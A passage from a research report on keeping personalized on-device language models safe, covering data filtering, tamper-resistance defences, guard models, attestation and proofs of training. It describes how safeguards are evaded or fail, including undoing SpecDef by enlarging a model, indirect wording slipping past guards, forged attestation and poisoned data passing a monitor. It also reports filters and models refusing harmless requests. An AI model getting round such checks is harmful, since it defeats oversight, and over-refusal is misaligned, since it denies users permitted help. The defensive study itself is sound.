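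The effect may be small partly because Moonshot began filtering data late in training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing data from the later stages could not take away what the base had already learned.

The other likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same skill as fixing it. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities so closely linked that it is still unclear whether filtering can separate them. The reported scores were also measured on the model as released, so they do not show how much training it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. It might not take much for a model that started at 81%.

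### What a user's own data could put back

A user's files may contain exactly the material that a developer filtered out. For example, a virologist with no harmful intent might personalize an assistant on her own papers and notes.

The virologist's assistant wouldn't need any training to use the papers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. An assistant personalized through its prompt would use the papers in the same way as soon as the virologist asked about her own work.

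Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. Filtering limits what the model knows, and circuit breaking complements it by restricting what the model can do with what it reads. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning on the subject combined with access to the abstracts. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly during training on harmless data, so personalization alone might leave the virologist's assistant with only filtering as a safeguard.

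For the virologist herself, the added danger seems small because she already has the papers and understands them better than a small model does. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model with search tools adds little if the user could search directly.

Relearning knowledge that was filtered out of the training data matters more if other people can use the resulting model. In federated learning, a laboratory's devices could unintentionally pass some of that knowledge into a model that thousands of people share. Second Me lets other people query a personal model, which would create the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test shared models for the filtered knowledge as well as for refusals.

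Training on personal data seems less likely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, because few people have hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text. The 126-step result is a reason for caution, but that training used text about the missing subject, not everyday emails.

### A limit on slowing later training

Many tamper-resistance methods can be understood as attempts to make harmful training slow. Rosati and colleagues worked out how far this idea can go. Training speed depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If the greatest curvature is L, the largest stable learning rate is about 1/L. Above it, each step overshoots and training falls apart. Even under favorable assumptions, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of L:

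steps ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

D is the distance from the starting weights to the target weights, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the final loss and the best possible loss. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 would require about 100 times as many steps.

Rosati and colleagues used this to build SpecDef, a defence that multiplies some components of the weights by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The model answers almost exactly as before, but the curvature is much higher. Training at ordinary learning rates then breaks the model, and rates low enough to be stable are too small to change the weights at normal numerical precision. Preparing ten layers of a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model took less than 15 seconds, and with a large enough multiplier, later training made the model collapse rather than become harmful.

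They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Suppose M is the largest multiplier of this kind anywhere in the model. By making the model about k times as large, the attacker can reduce M to

M^(1/k)

If M is 10,000, an attacker can bring it down to 10 with a model four times as large. If the developer raises M 10,000-fold, to 100 million, the attacker needs a model eight times as large, which is only double the size needed before.

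The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about the network and its data. It does not show that every possible safeguard must fail. In particular, an attacker would still need data to teach a model something it never learned. But even without this result, slowing training may be a weak barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

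Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing training to prevent accidental misuse, but not to defend against motivated attackers. Personalization on a phone seems to fit the first case, because the phone's training program will not enlarge the model to get around a safeguard. Yet SpecDef would be a poor fit for personalization, because it slows all training, whatever the data. The 20-billion-weight model collapsed under LoRA training as well, so an attempt to teach an assistant its owner's style would probably ruin the assistant.

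SpecDef might suit a developer that wants to forbid all local training. The phone could still personalize the assistant through prompts, or perhaps through a hypernetwork like the one Augenstein and colleagues propose, which needs no training on the device.

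## Can a separate filter protect users when the model itself has changed?

A separate filter can block much of the harmful text a personalized model produces, because personalization changes the model but not the filter. Filters work best on plainly worded requests for widely recognized kinds of harm. They are much less effective against bad advice or an assistant's harmful actions, and they don't protect users when a model runs outside the platform that supplies them.

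### How a guard model works

A guard model can check a request alone or together with the answer. If the verdict is "unsafe", the surrounding software withholds the text. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) points out that a guard model like Llama Guard 3 does not influence how the main model writes.

Most guard models can check an answer only after it is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that checks each token as the main model writes it, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway. Another version adds a third label, "controversial", so strict and lenient apps can treat the same text differently.

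A guard model has its own weights, so it works unmodified with different models, as *DecipherGuard* (2025) points out, while developers have to repeat safety training for each new version of a model. Local personalization gives every user a different version, but the guard model can be identical on every device, so its developer can test it once and repair it with a software update.

Probes, another kind of monitor, lack this advantage. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal states instead of its text, so it needs very little extra memory. But *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that probes are tightly coupled to one model's internal states. A personal adapter changes those states, so a probe that worked on the shipped model might fail on the personalized one.

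Personalizing the filter as well would be risky. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes training three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and warns that fine-tuning can make guard models unsafe.

### The filters on today's devices

The Windows filter for Phi Silica covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. App developers can choose how severe the content in each category may be, with separate limits for prompts and answers. The default limit is medium, and a stricter setting allows only the mildest content. No setting lets the model return content that the filter rates as most severe.

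That fixed limit covers only the worst material. In the similar filter for Microsoft's cloud models, "high" severity means explicit and severe harmful instructions, while "medium" can include depictions of people seeking or carrying out harmful instructions.

Phi Silica's filter is the most relevant to personalization because Microsoft still lets outside developers add adapters. In Microsoft's sample code, the adapter is an option in the call to the model and the filter has separate settings, so an app can load an adapter without changing those settings. However, Microsoft's transparency note for Phi Silica says that filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk of jailbreaks, and it advises developers to add user reporting and human review of flagged content. On a private device, human review would require the user to share the flagged text.

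Apple's filter also checks both inputs and outputs. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the inputs include an app's instructions and tool calls as well as the user's prompt. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers even when someone has written a prompt to evade the input check. For its 2026 models, Apple uses language-specific guardrail models and has native speakers help refine its tests.

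Android's AICore runs Gemini Nano. Google's diagram of AICore shows safety checks before and after the component that holds the model's weights and LoRA adapters. Android isolates AICore from most other software, and changing the list of exceptions requires a full system update, so an ordinary app can't simply replace these checks.

### How accurate are small guard models?

A guard model has to share the device's memory with the assistant. At 4 bits per weight, one with 0.6 billion weights would take up about 0.3 GB, and one with 8 billion would take up about 4 GB. *TRACE* (2026) lists guard models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, so size alone doesn't rule out a filter on a phone.

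Small guard models can score close to much larger ones. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model 23 to 90 times smaller than the ones it was compared with. The model scored within 1.7 F1 points of the best model on prompts and had the second-best average score on answers.

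Benchmark scores can be misleading, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate overall, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard, was right on 91% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. It may have learned the style of the public benchmarks or been trained on some of them. Rewording the instructions for ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-weight guard model, also changed its accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points.

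False alarms are also a serious problem. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts. Their own 4-billion-weight guard model flagged 9.8%, though they work for a company designing a chip to run it. At a rate of 17.8%, someone who sent 50 harmless requests would get about nine false alarms a day if they sent that many daily. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, since it depends on what people ask and how strictly the developer sets the filter.

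### Guards and models often miss the same requests

A filter adds protection only when it stops something the model would have answered. The number of harmful requests that get past both is

requests the model would answer × share of those that the guard misses

Most tests of guard models measure recall on all harmful requests, including those the protected model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall on the harmful requests that the protected model answers.

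Karne prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests, all with the same intent. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Most of the answers to the indirect versions were harmful.

Karne then tested four guard models, each set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. They screened requests only.

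| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, among those Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The guards did worst on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, apparently because the guards and Gemma both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by keeping the text of indirect requests the same but changing Qwen3Guard's internal states to resemble those for blunt requests. The share of indirect requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

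Combining monitors helped little. Each pair flagged a request if either monitor did, and with total false alarms held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor. The monitors mostly missed the same requests, whereas the usual case for defence-in-depth depends on different layers missing different things.

But the results are more encouraging for a model that has lost its refusals through personalization. The losses in fine-tuning studies mostly involve plainly worded requests, which guard models catch best. Suppose personalization caused a model to answer 30% of Karne's blunt requests (194). If Qwen3Guard still flagged 99% of those, only about two would get through. About 250 of the indirect requests get through even without personalization. A filter could therefore make up for much of the accidental damage, but it does little about weaknesses the shipped model already had.

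Karne also reduced that weakness by training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests, along with harmless requests rewritten the same way. In a held-out test, the filter's recall on the indirect requests Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. However, false alarms on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. A refined version halved that rate. A platform owner could do this training before release without any user's data.

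These tests used single requests in English, and all four guards had at least 7 billion weights. Smaller ones on phones might do worse.

### Answers in an unfamiliar style

Personalization changes how an assistant writes, so its answers may differ from the text that a filter was trained to check. There seem to be no direct tests of filters on answers from models trained on one person's data. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many of the single-letter answers that Qwen models gave after multiple-choice training, but a personal assistant would rarely answer with a single letter.

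The closest other evidence comes from *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which tested a safety method for a different kind of text generator. The method made the generator discuss the user's topic more and refuse less flatly. Llama Guard flagged some of the resulting answers even though they were harmless, and it also passed an answer that the researchers considered harmful.

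Some guard models are more sensitive to style than others. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the tone or framing around an unchanged harmful answer noticeably altered one guard's verdicts and had almost no effect on another's. A developer choosing a filter for personalized models could test each candidate on the same harmful answers rewritten in many people's styles.

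Output filters may be much less reliable against deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. Those judges score research results, but output filters also have to decide whether an answer is harmful.

### False alarms can lead developers to turn filters off

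In the Apple forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, app developers complained that the filter in test versions of the 2025 operating systems blocked mainstream political news and questions about purifying water while camping. One developer reported that it blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about fictional countries, which the next test version fixed. These are complaints about unfinished software, so they don't show how often the filter was wrong.

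An Apple engineer suggested a setting that turns the filter off for tasks such as summarizing articles. A developer reported in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text* that the model itself often refused even with the filter off. Here, the model's refusals still provided a second layer of protection. If personalization had weakened them, an app using that setting might have had neither protection.

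Private writing is especially likely to cause false alarms. One developer in the first thread tested the model on a personal journal, and the filter blocked an entry that mentioned a violent crime against a friend. The developer considered switching to a downloaded model whenever this happened, but then Apple's filter wouldn't check the most sensitive entries. Personalizing the assistant wouldn't solve the problem, because the filter doesn't learn from the owner's data. An AI assistant personalized for a pharmacist might learn to answer questions about overdoses, but the self-harm filter could still block its answers.

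A false alarm can also cause harm directly. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer of an app for reducing social media use describes using Apple's model to check whether a user seems deeply distressed, so that the app can offer crisis support. The filter often blocks the request, leaving the app without an answer.

### What content filters leave out

The four categories in the Windows filter don't include malware or fraud, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found models especially compliant after harmless training. Microsoft also provides a default blocklist of terms and patterns, but a convincing fraudulent email may not contain any of them.

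Bad advice is harder to filter because it can look like good advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or personal finance made it behave badly on a wide range of other questions. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained on bad medical advice gave coherent but harmful advice about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers deliberately used incorrect advice, so training on ordinary messages should be much less dangerous. But some people's notes contain a lot of mistaken health advice, and a filter for violence or hate isn't designed to catch an assistant repeating it.

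Flattery poses a similar problem. An assistant that praises all of its owner's business plans could contribute to a bad decision without writing anything a content filter would flag as harmful.

Some guard models accept custom categories, so a developer could write a rule against flattery or unsafe medical advice. The guard would still have to recognize which advice is wrong, and a model small enough for a phone may lack the knowledge to do that. Apple leaves some of this work to app developers. It gives the example of a recipe app, which should warn users about allergens because a bagel with nuts is dangerous only to certain people.

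Harmful actions need yet another kind of check. An assistant might find a private file, attach it to an email and send it to the wrong person, even though the email's text contains nothing objectionable. A filter that checks one prompt or answer at a time could miss a danger that only becomes clear over several steps. *UniGuard* (2026) compares ordinary content guards with AgentDoG, a guard designed to find risks in a whole sequence of tool uses and their results.

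### Filters depend on who controls the platform

For a well-meaning user, a filter that comes with the operating system is a useful second layer of protection. It can also limit the damage from a poisoned shared model if the developer trains the filter separately, because participants then can't change the filter's weights. But it wouldn't help against the attack Al Mamun and colleagues studied, which teaches a model to refuse harmless questions. The filter would let those refusals through because a polite refusal looks safe.

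A determined owner can run another model without a filter. Developers who bring another model to a Windows app have to arrange filtering themselves, which Microsoft recommends as good practice. Platform filters therefore protect people only while they use the platform's own model or an app whose developer has added a filter.

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) shows in simulations that small changes to stored weights can also weaken a local model's safety. Both the model and its filter therefore need integrity checks.

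## Can a device prove how its model was trained without revealing the data?

An ordinary integrity check can confirm that a shipped model or filter has not changed. A personalized model is supposed to change, so the developer would need evidence about how it changed. The device could provide that evidence by having a protected processor sign a statement about which program it ran, or by computing a mathematical proof that the training followed a set procedure. Signed statements already work on servers. Mathematical proofs of fine-tuning exist, but producing one takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. Neither method shows that the finished model still refuses harmful requests, unless the procedure includes a test of that.

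### Four separate claims

A certificate for a personalized model could cover any of these claims:

1. The starting model was the approved one. A device can show this with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The approved training program ran, including any defences built into it, such as added refusals.
3. The training data passed a stated check, such as a scan for harmful content.
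4. The model now in use is the one that came out of that training.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An owner could run the approved program on a model whose refusals somebody had already removed. Or the owner could train a well-behaved adapter, obtain a certificate for it and then load a different one. To support the fourth claim, the operating system would have to compare the adapter's hash with the certificate every time it loads the model.

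### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere confirm which program is running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter. Google uses it for the Gboard keyboard, to find popular new words that the keyboard's dictionary lacks. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe the system, which runs on AMD processors with a protection feature called SEV-SNP. At its center is the ledger, a program that controls the keys to the data that phones upload. The process works roughly like this:

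1. The server's processor records hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the ledger program.
2. The processor signs this record with a key unique to that chip, which the chip maker vouches for.
3. The ledger creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes the one that encrypts data, with a signature tied to the attestation, and keeps the one that decrypts it.
4. Each phone checks the signatures. It also checks that a tamper-resistant public log lists the ledger's software and the rules for using the data.
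5. The phone encrypts its new words and uploads them with those rules attached.
6. The ledger releases decryption keys only to programs that the rules allow and that run in a properly configured TEE.

The rules for new words allow two stages of processing. The first limits how many words each phone can contribute and begins the count. The second finishes the count, adds random noise and drops words that fall below a threshold. Google's analysts receive only the final list. In two days, the system found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from the dictionary.

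In this system, the server proves itself to the phone. With local personalization, the phone would instead have to give the developer evidence about the model trained on it. The same steps could work in principle. The phone's processor would measure the training program, the program would record hashes of the starting model and the finished adapter, and the processor would sign the result. The developer would receive the hashes and the outcome of any data check, but none of the user's messages.

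That could support the first three claims, although the evidence about the data would be limited. The program can scan the files it receives, but it cannot verify that they are the owner's real messages. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data someone used.

### What the developer would have to trust

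With attestation, the developer no longer has to trust the person who runs the machine, but still has to trust the chip maker and the measured code. The signature only identifies the program, so somebody still has to read the source code to confirm that the program does what its publisher claims. This is why Google publishes the code.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design behind Google's system, argues that the system's privacy claims hold if either the chip maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. The first version of the design does not cover physical tampering with the hardware, flaws in the processor, or side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of operations.

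Attacks published in 2026 show that these threats are real. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, the AMD feature that Google uses. The attack lets someone who controls the server's underlying software read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to read data from machines that SEV-SNP protects. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a low-cost device fitted to a server's memory to forge attestation reports on TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP. The device can also interfere with protected machines on AMD processors.

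A client can verify a genuine server through attestation and still send its data to a different, malicious machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and found that none prevented this.

These weaknesses undermine different parts of the claim. An attacker who can read protected memory makes the data no longer private, though the approved program may still have run. If an attacker can forge reports, the developer can no longer rely on a report to show which program ran, because a forged one would look genuine.

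An attacker would need control of a server's underlying software or physical access to a data center to attack Google's system in these ways. A phone's owner already has the hardware and can take as long as they like. The threats that Eichner and colleagues set aside would therefore be among the most important if phones had to prove to a developer how they trained a model. But the 2026 attacks targeted server processors, so they are only indirect evidence about phones.

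### What phones and laptops can attest

SEV-SNP and TDX are features of server processors, so ordinary phones and laptops don't have them. Many phones have protected components, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, but these are built for small jobs like guarding encryption keys and aren't suited to training a model with billions of weights.

A phone or laptop could attest to its operating system instead. Android phones can produce a signed statement that they started with an approved system, and many Windows laptops have a security chip that records which software started the computer. The platform owner could then rely on the operating system to run the right training program and load the right adapter. This is weaker than a TEE because a flaw anywhere in the operating system might let the device's owner interfere with the training. But these devices already have the necessary hardware, and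 this approach might be enough to detect crude tampering.

Another option is to train the personal adapter on an attested server. The phone would verify the server, then encrypt the owner's messages and upload them. An approved program would train the adapter, run a refusal test and return the adapter encrypted. The developer would learn only whether the adapter passed. Eichner and colleagues write that their design can privately train models as large as language models. In 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected Google to apply it to Gboard's models soon.

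The disadvantage is that the messages leave the phone, so a flaw like the one in *SKYFALL* could expose them. Training locally without a proof avoids that risk, and a user could reasonably prefer it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a device prove to the developer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Its security depends on mathematical assumptions rather than on trust in a chip maker.

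*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks of such proofs, two of which are commitments and lookups. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and training examples, so the device cannot change them afterwards but can still prove facts about them. A lookup handles functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication. The device proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

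The third, sumcheck, handles matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum, and sumcheck lets the developer verify a sum without adding it up. Suppose the device has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 10 and claims that they add up to 20. It treats them as the values of one formula at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1:

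f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 6xy

The check then takes three steps:

1. The device adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + 4x. The developer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 12 = 20.
2. The developer picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives g(5) = 28. The device sends h(y) = f(5, y) = −2 + 32y, and the developer checks that h(0) + h(1) = −2 + 30 = 28.
3. The developer picks a random value for y, say 3, which gives h(3) = 94. The device uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) is also 94.

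A device that falsely claimed a total of 21 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false g would almost certainly be wrong at the x the developer picked. The error would then carry through to the last step. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Real proofs draw the random values from a very large range. They also conceal g and h, which would otherwise leak information about the private numbers.

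### How large a model can researchers handle?

Most early proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The largest model in a published proof of fine-tuning now has 13 billion weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of single LoRA training steps, each on one example. For OPT-13B, one step took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds to compute the commitments, on a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

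Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, later measured the same system with longer examples. With 2,048 tokens, a step for a 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds and 45 GB of memory, more than the 40 GB version of the GPU has. A 7-billion-weight model needed 39.9 GB. The iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used allows an app about 6 GB.

Proving would also take far too long on a phone. For a 3-billion-weight model, Liao and colleagues report 122 seconds of proving per step and 156 seconds for commitments. At those speeds, the data-center GPU would need about 4.2 days to prove the 3,000 training steps for 1,000 emails, or up to 9.7 days if it had to repeat every commitment at each step. An iPhone could do the training itself in under two hours.

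The phone can't have an ordinary server compute the proof, because the server would need the private data. The phone could use a server with a TEE, but that server could attest to the training directly, making the proof unnecessary.

Akgül and colleagues report much shorter proof times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step with 2,048 tokens, but it is unclear whether their method is faster because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported. Akgül's method combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate of about 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

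The time these proofs take may fall quickly. For running a model, Xia and colleagues list an older system that needed about 0.39 seconds per token with 13 billion weights. Attestable, a newer commercial system, has a reported time of 0.019 seconds with 31 billion weights on a newer GPU. That is about 20 times faster, although the two figures are not directly comparable. A similar gain for training would cut the 4.2 days to about five hours, still on a data-center GPU.

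It would also be cheaper to check only some of the steps. The same three researchers took this approach in a second paper. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, had the trainer seal a record of every step before learning which ones an auditor would repeat. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

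where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a single false step and a 41% chance of catching one of ten. Choosing steps with unusual training statistics sometimes made the audit cheaper and sometimes more expensive, depending on the kind of cheating.

ReplayAudit requires the auditor to see the training examples and the intermediate weights, so it isn't suitable for private messages. A private version could use zero-knowledge proofs for the selected steps. Proving 10 of the phone's 3,000 steps would take about 20 minutes on the data-center GPU, not counting commitments. But a device that cheated on 1% of the steps would go undetected about 90% of the time.

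### A proof of procedure is not a proof of behavior

Even if all of this worked perfectly, two users could receive equally valid certificates for models that differ greatly in safety. Both could have started with the approved model and run the approved program on data that passed the approved scan. Two harmless datasets produced such a difference in the safety-offset study, and a different random seed can also change the result.

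ReplayAudit checks only whether the selected training steps match the records. Its threat model does not cover harmful data that the trainer has properly recorded, and Xia and colleagues state that a successful audit does not establish the quality of the final model.

Certificates about the data have a similar problem. Akgül and colleagues propose a system that can prove that the data came from declared sources and followed rules about licences and quotas, but none of this concerns refusals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system called ZkAudit. The trainer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later choose a calculation and request its result. In principle, they could choose a classifier that looks for harmful content.

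A certificate that the classifier found nothing would not prove that the model is safe. Training on harmless messages can weaken refusals, leaving the classifier nothing to detect. Harmful training data can also get through. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a monitor similar to those the company uses in production, yet made a small research model misaligned. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The data was also found through a deliberate search, so the result is more worrying for a shared model that somebody wants to poison than for a person training on ordinary emails.

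A data check could also estimate how much each example is likely to weaken refusals, as the risk scores of Wang and colleagues do. A certificate that all the examples had low scores would be better evidence of how the finished model behaves than a certificate that none was harmful. It would still be a prediction, and researchers have tested such predictions mainly on public datasets.

### Including a test in the proof

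Proof that a device followed an approved training procedure can also provide evidence about the model's behavior if the procedure includes a test. The approved program could send the finished adapter a set of harmful requests and include the results in the signed statement. With attestation, proving the results would take little more time than running the test, because the hardware certifies whatever the program does.

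Zero-knowledge proofs would make the test possible, but it would take a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the finished model's score, not the training steps. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then proves the model's score on that text. Liang and colleagues suggest a set of refusals as one possible test.

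A 512-token test would take an estimated 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-weight model and 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Committing to the weights would add about two minutes per billion weights, but only once per model. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. If each of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench needed its own 512-token pass, proving the results for one of the smaller models would take five to seven hours on a data-center GPU.

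The default score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a written refusal. It does not assess the answers the model actually writes. A personalized model might score badly because it refuses in its owner's style, while another might assign a fairly high probability to the stock refusal and still comply on some attempts. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate covers one stated property and does not guarantee safety more broadly.

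### Who would benefit from a proof?

A well-meaning user gains little from proving to the developer how the model was trained, because the training program's defences work whether or not the phone produces a certificate. A certificate could still reveal that malware or a faulty app had replaced the model. The certificate would matter more if other people relied on the model, as they can with Second Me, because they have no other way of knowing how its owner trained it.

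Proofs are more useful against a participant who poisons a shared model. In federated learning, a server could reject updates from participants that don't prove they ran the approved program. This would stop a participant from skipping the step that limits the size of each update, even when secure aggregation keeps the server from reading individual updates. It could also stop a participant from turning off an on-device data filter like the one in FedDetox.

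Zero-knowledge proofs might be a practical way to show how a small model was trained without revealing the data. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, a system that proves that training limited each example's influence and added the promised noise. It handles networks with up to 11.2 million weights, more than the Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe. It takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, but its memory use could be a problem on a phone.

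But the participant can still choose the data. The malicious clients that Ye and colleagues simulated followed the ordinary training procedure, so they could have produced a valid proof of it. A certified data filter would catch some of their training examples, but a participant who could test examples against the filter might learn to get past it.

An owner who wants to remove the safeguards doesn't need a certificate, because an open-weight model runs without one. A certificate affects this owner only if devices without one lose access to something. For example, a platform operator could refuse to load uncertified adapters into its assistant, or a network of personal models could exclude uncertified members.

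## Can developers measure safety across devices they cannot look into?

Each device can test its own personalized model, and the developer can collect the results in a form that hides which devices failed. Apple and Google already collect other statistics this way, but neither appears to have published a count of how often personalized models stop refusing requests they should refuse. Such a count would reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one, and its accuracy would depend on the quality of the test each device runs.

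### Testing each update before using it

Google tried something similar on phones, but to measure accuracy rather than safety. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) personalized a keyboard model with 1.4 million weights. Each phone trained the model on the older 80% of its stored typing data, compared the shipped and personalized models on the newest 20%, and uploaded only the change in scores. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19%, but one combination of settings lowered it by 1.9 points. The researchers therefore proposed letting a phone use its personalized model only if that model passes the comparison. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a similar Apple system, first used for speech recognition.

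A gate for refusals could work like this:

1. The phone keeps its current adapter and trains a new one.
2. It sends a fixed set of requests to the model with each adapter. Some are harmful, and others are harmless but sound dangerous.
3. A judge on the phone classifies the answers.
4. If the new adapter makes the model answer more harmful requests or refuse more harmless ones, the phone deletes it and keeps the old one.

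The keyboard test needed the owner's typing, but this one uses no private data because the developer writes the requests.

The harmless requests expose a model that passes by refusing almost everything. After one repair that Lee and colleagues tested, a model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which adjusts the guidance and filters around a model, keeps an update only if unsafe behavior falls and refusals of harmless prompts do not rise. It also saves every version so that it can restore an earlier one exactly. A phone could do this with little storage by using LoRA adapters.

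The closest test of such a gate comes from *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report on Kicker, a health assistant whose updates changed its written instructions, not its weights. The experiment used two risky updates, one of which pushed the assistant to clear the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. Across three models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these updates, 12 for safety reasons and 8 for usefulness reasons. Without the gate, the updates would have raised violations by one model, Qwen3-14B, from 21 of 140 attack runs to 39 or 55, depending on the update. Because both updates were designed to be risky, the experiment provides little evidence of how often the gate would reject a good one.

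A phone would have to repeat its test after every update. Checking only whether the assistant's drafts are improving is not enough. *Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated fine-tuning damaged the reliability of a model's uncertainty estimates about 3.4 times as fast as its accuracy. At 20 tokens per second, a phone could write 500 answers of 100 tokens each in about 42 minutes, which is feasible overnight.

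The phone should also record which files it tested. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes an automatic file migration that changed the weights of locally run models partway through an experiment. Storing a hash of the model and adapter with the result would show when the phone needs to test again.

### What a passing score means

Suppose a personalized model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this happening is

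(1 − p)^500

If the true failure rate is 0.6%, the chance of a perfect score on 500 requests is about 5%. A perfect score therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. For any large number of requests, n, this upper limit is about 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.6% can still matter, because an owner who sent 200 such requests would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The limit is higher if the test requests are not independent. If the 500 requests are ten rewordings of each of 50 questions, they may give little more information than 50 independent requests, which would raise the limit to about 6%.

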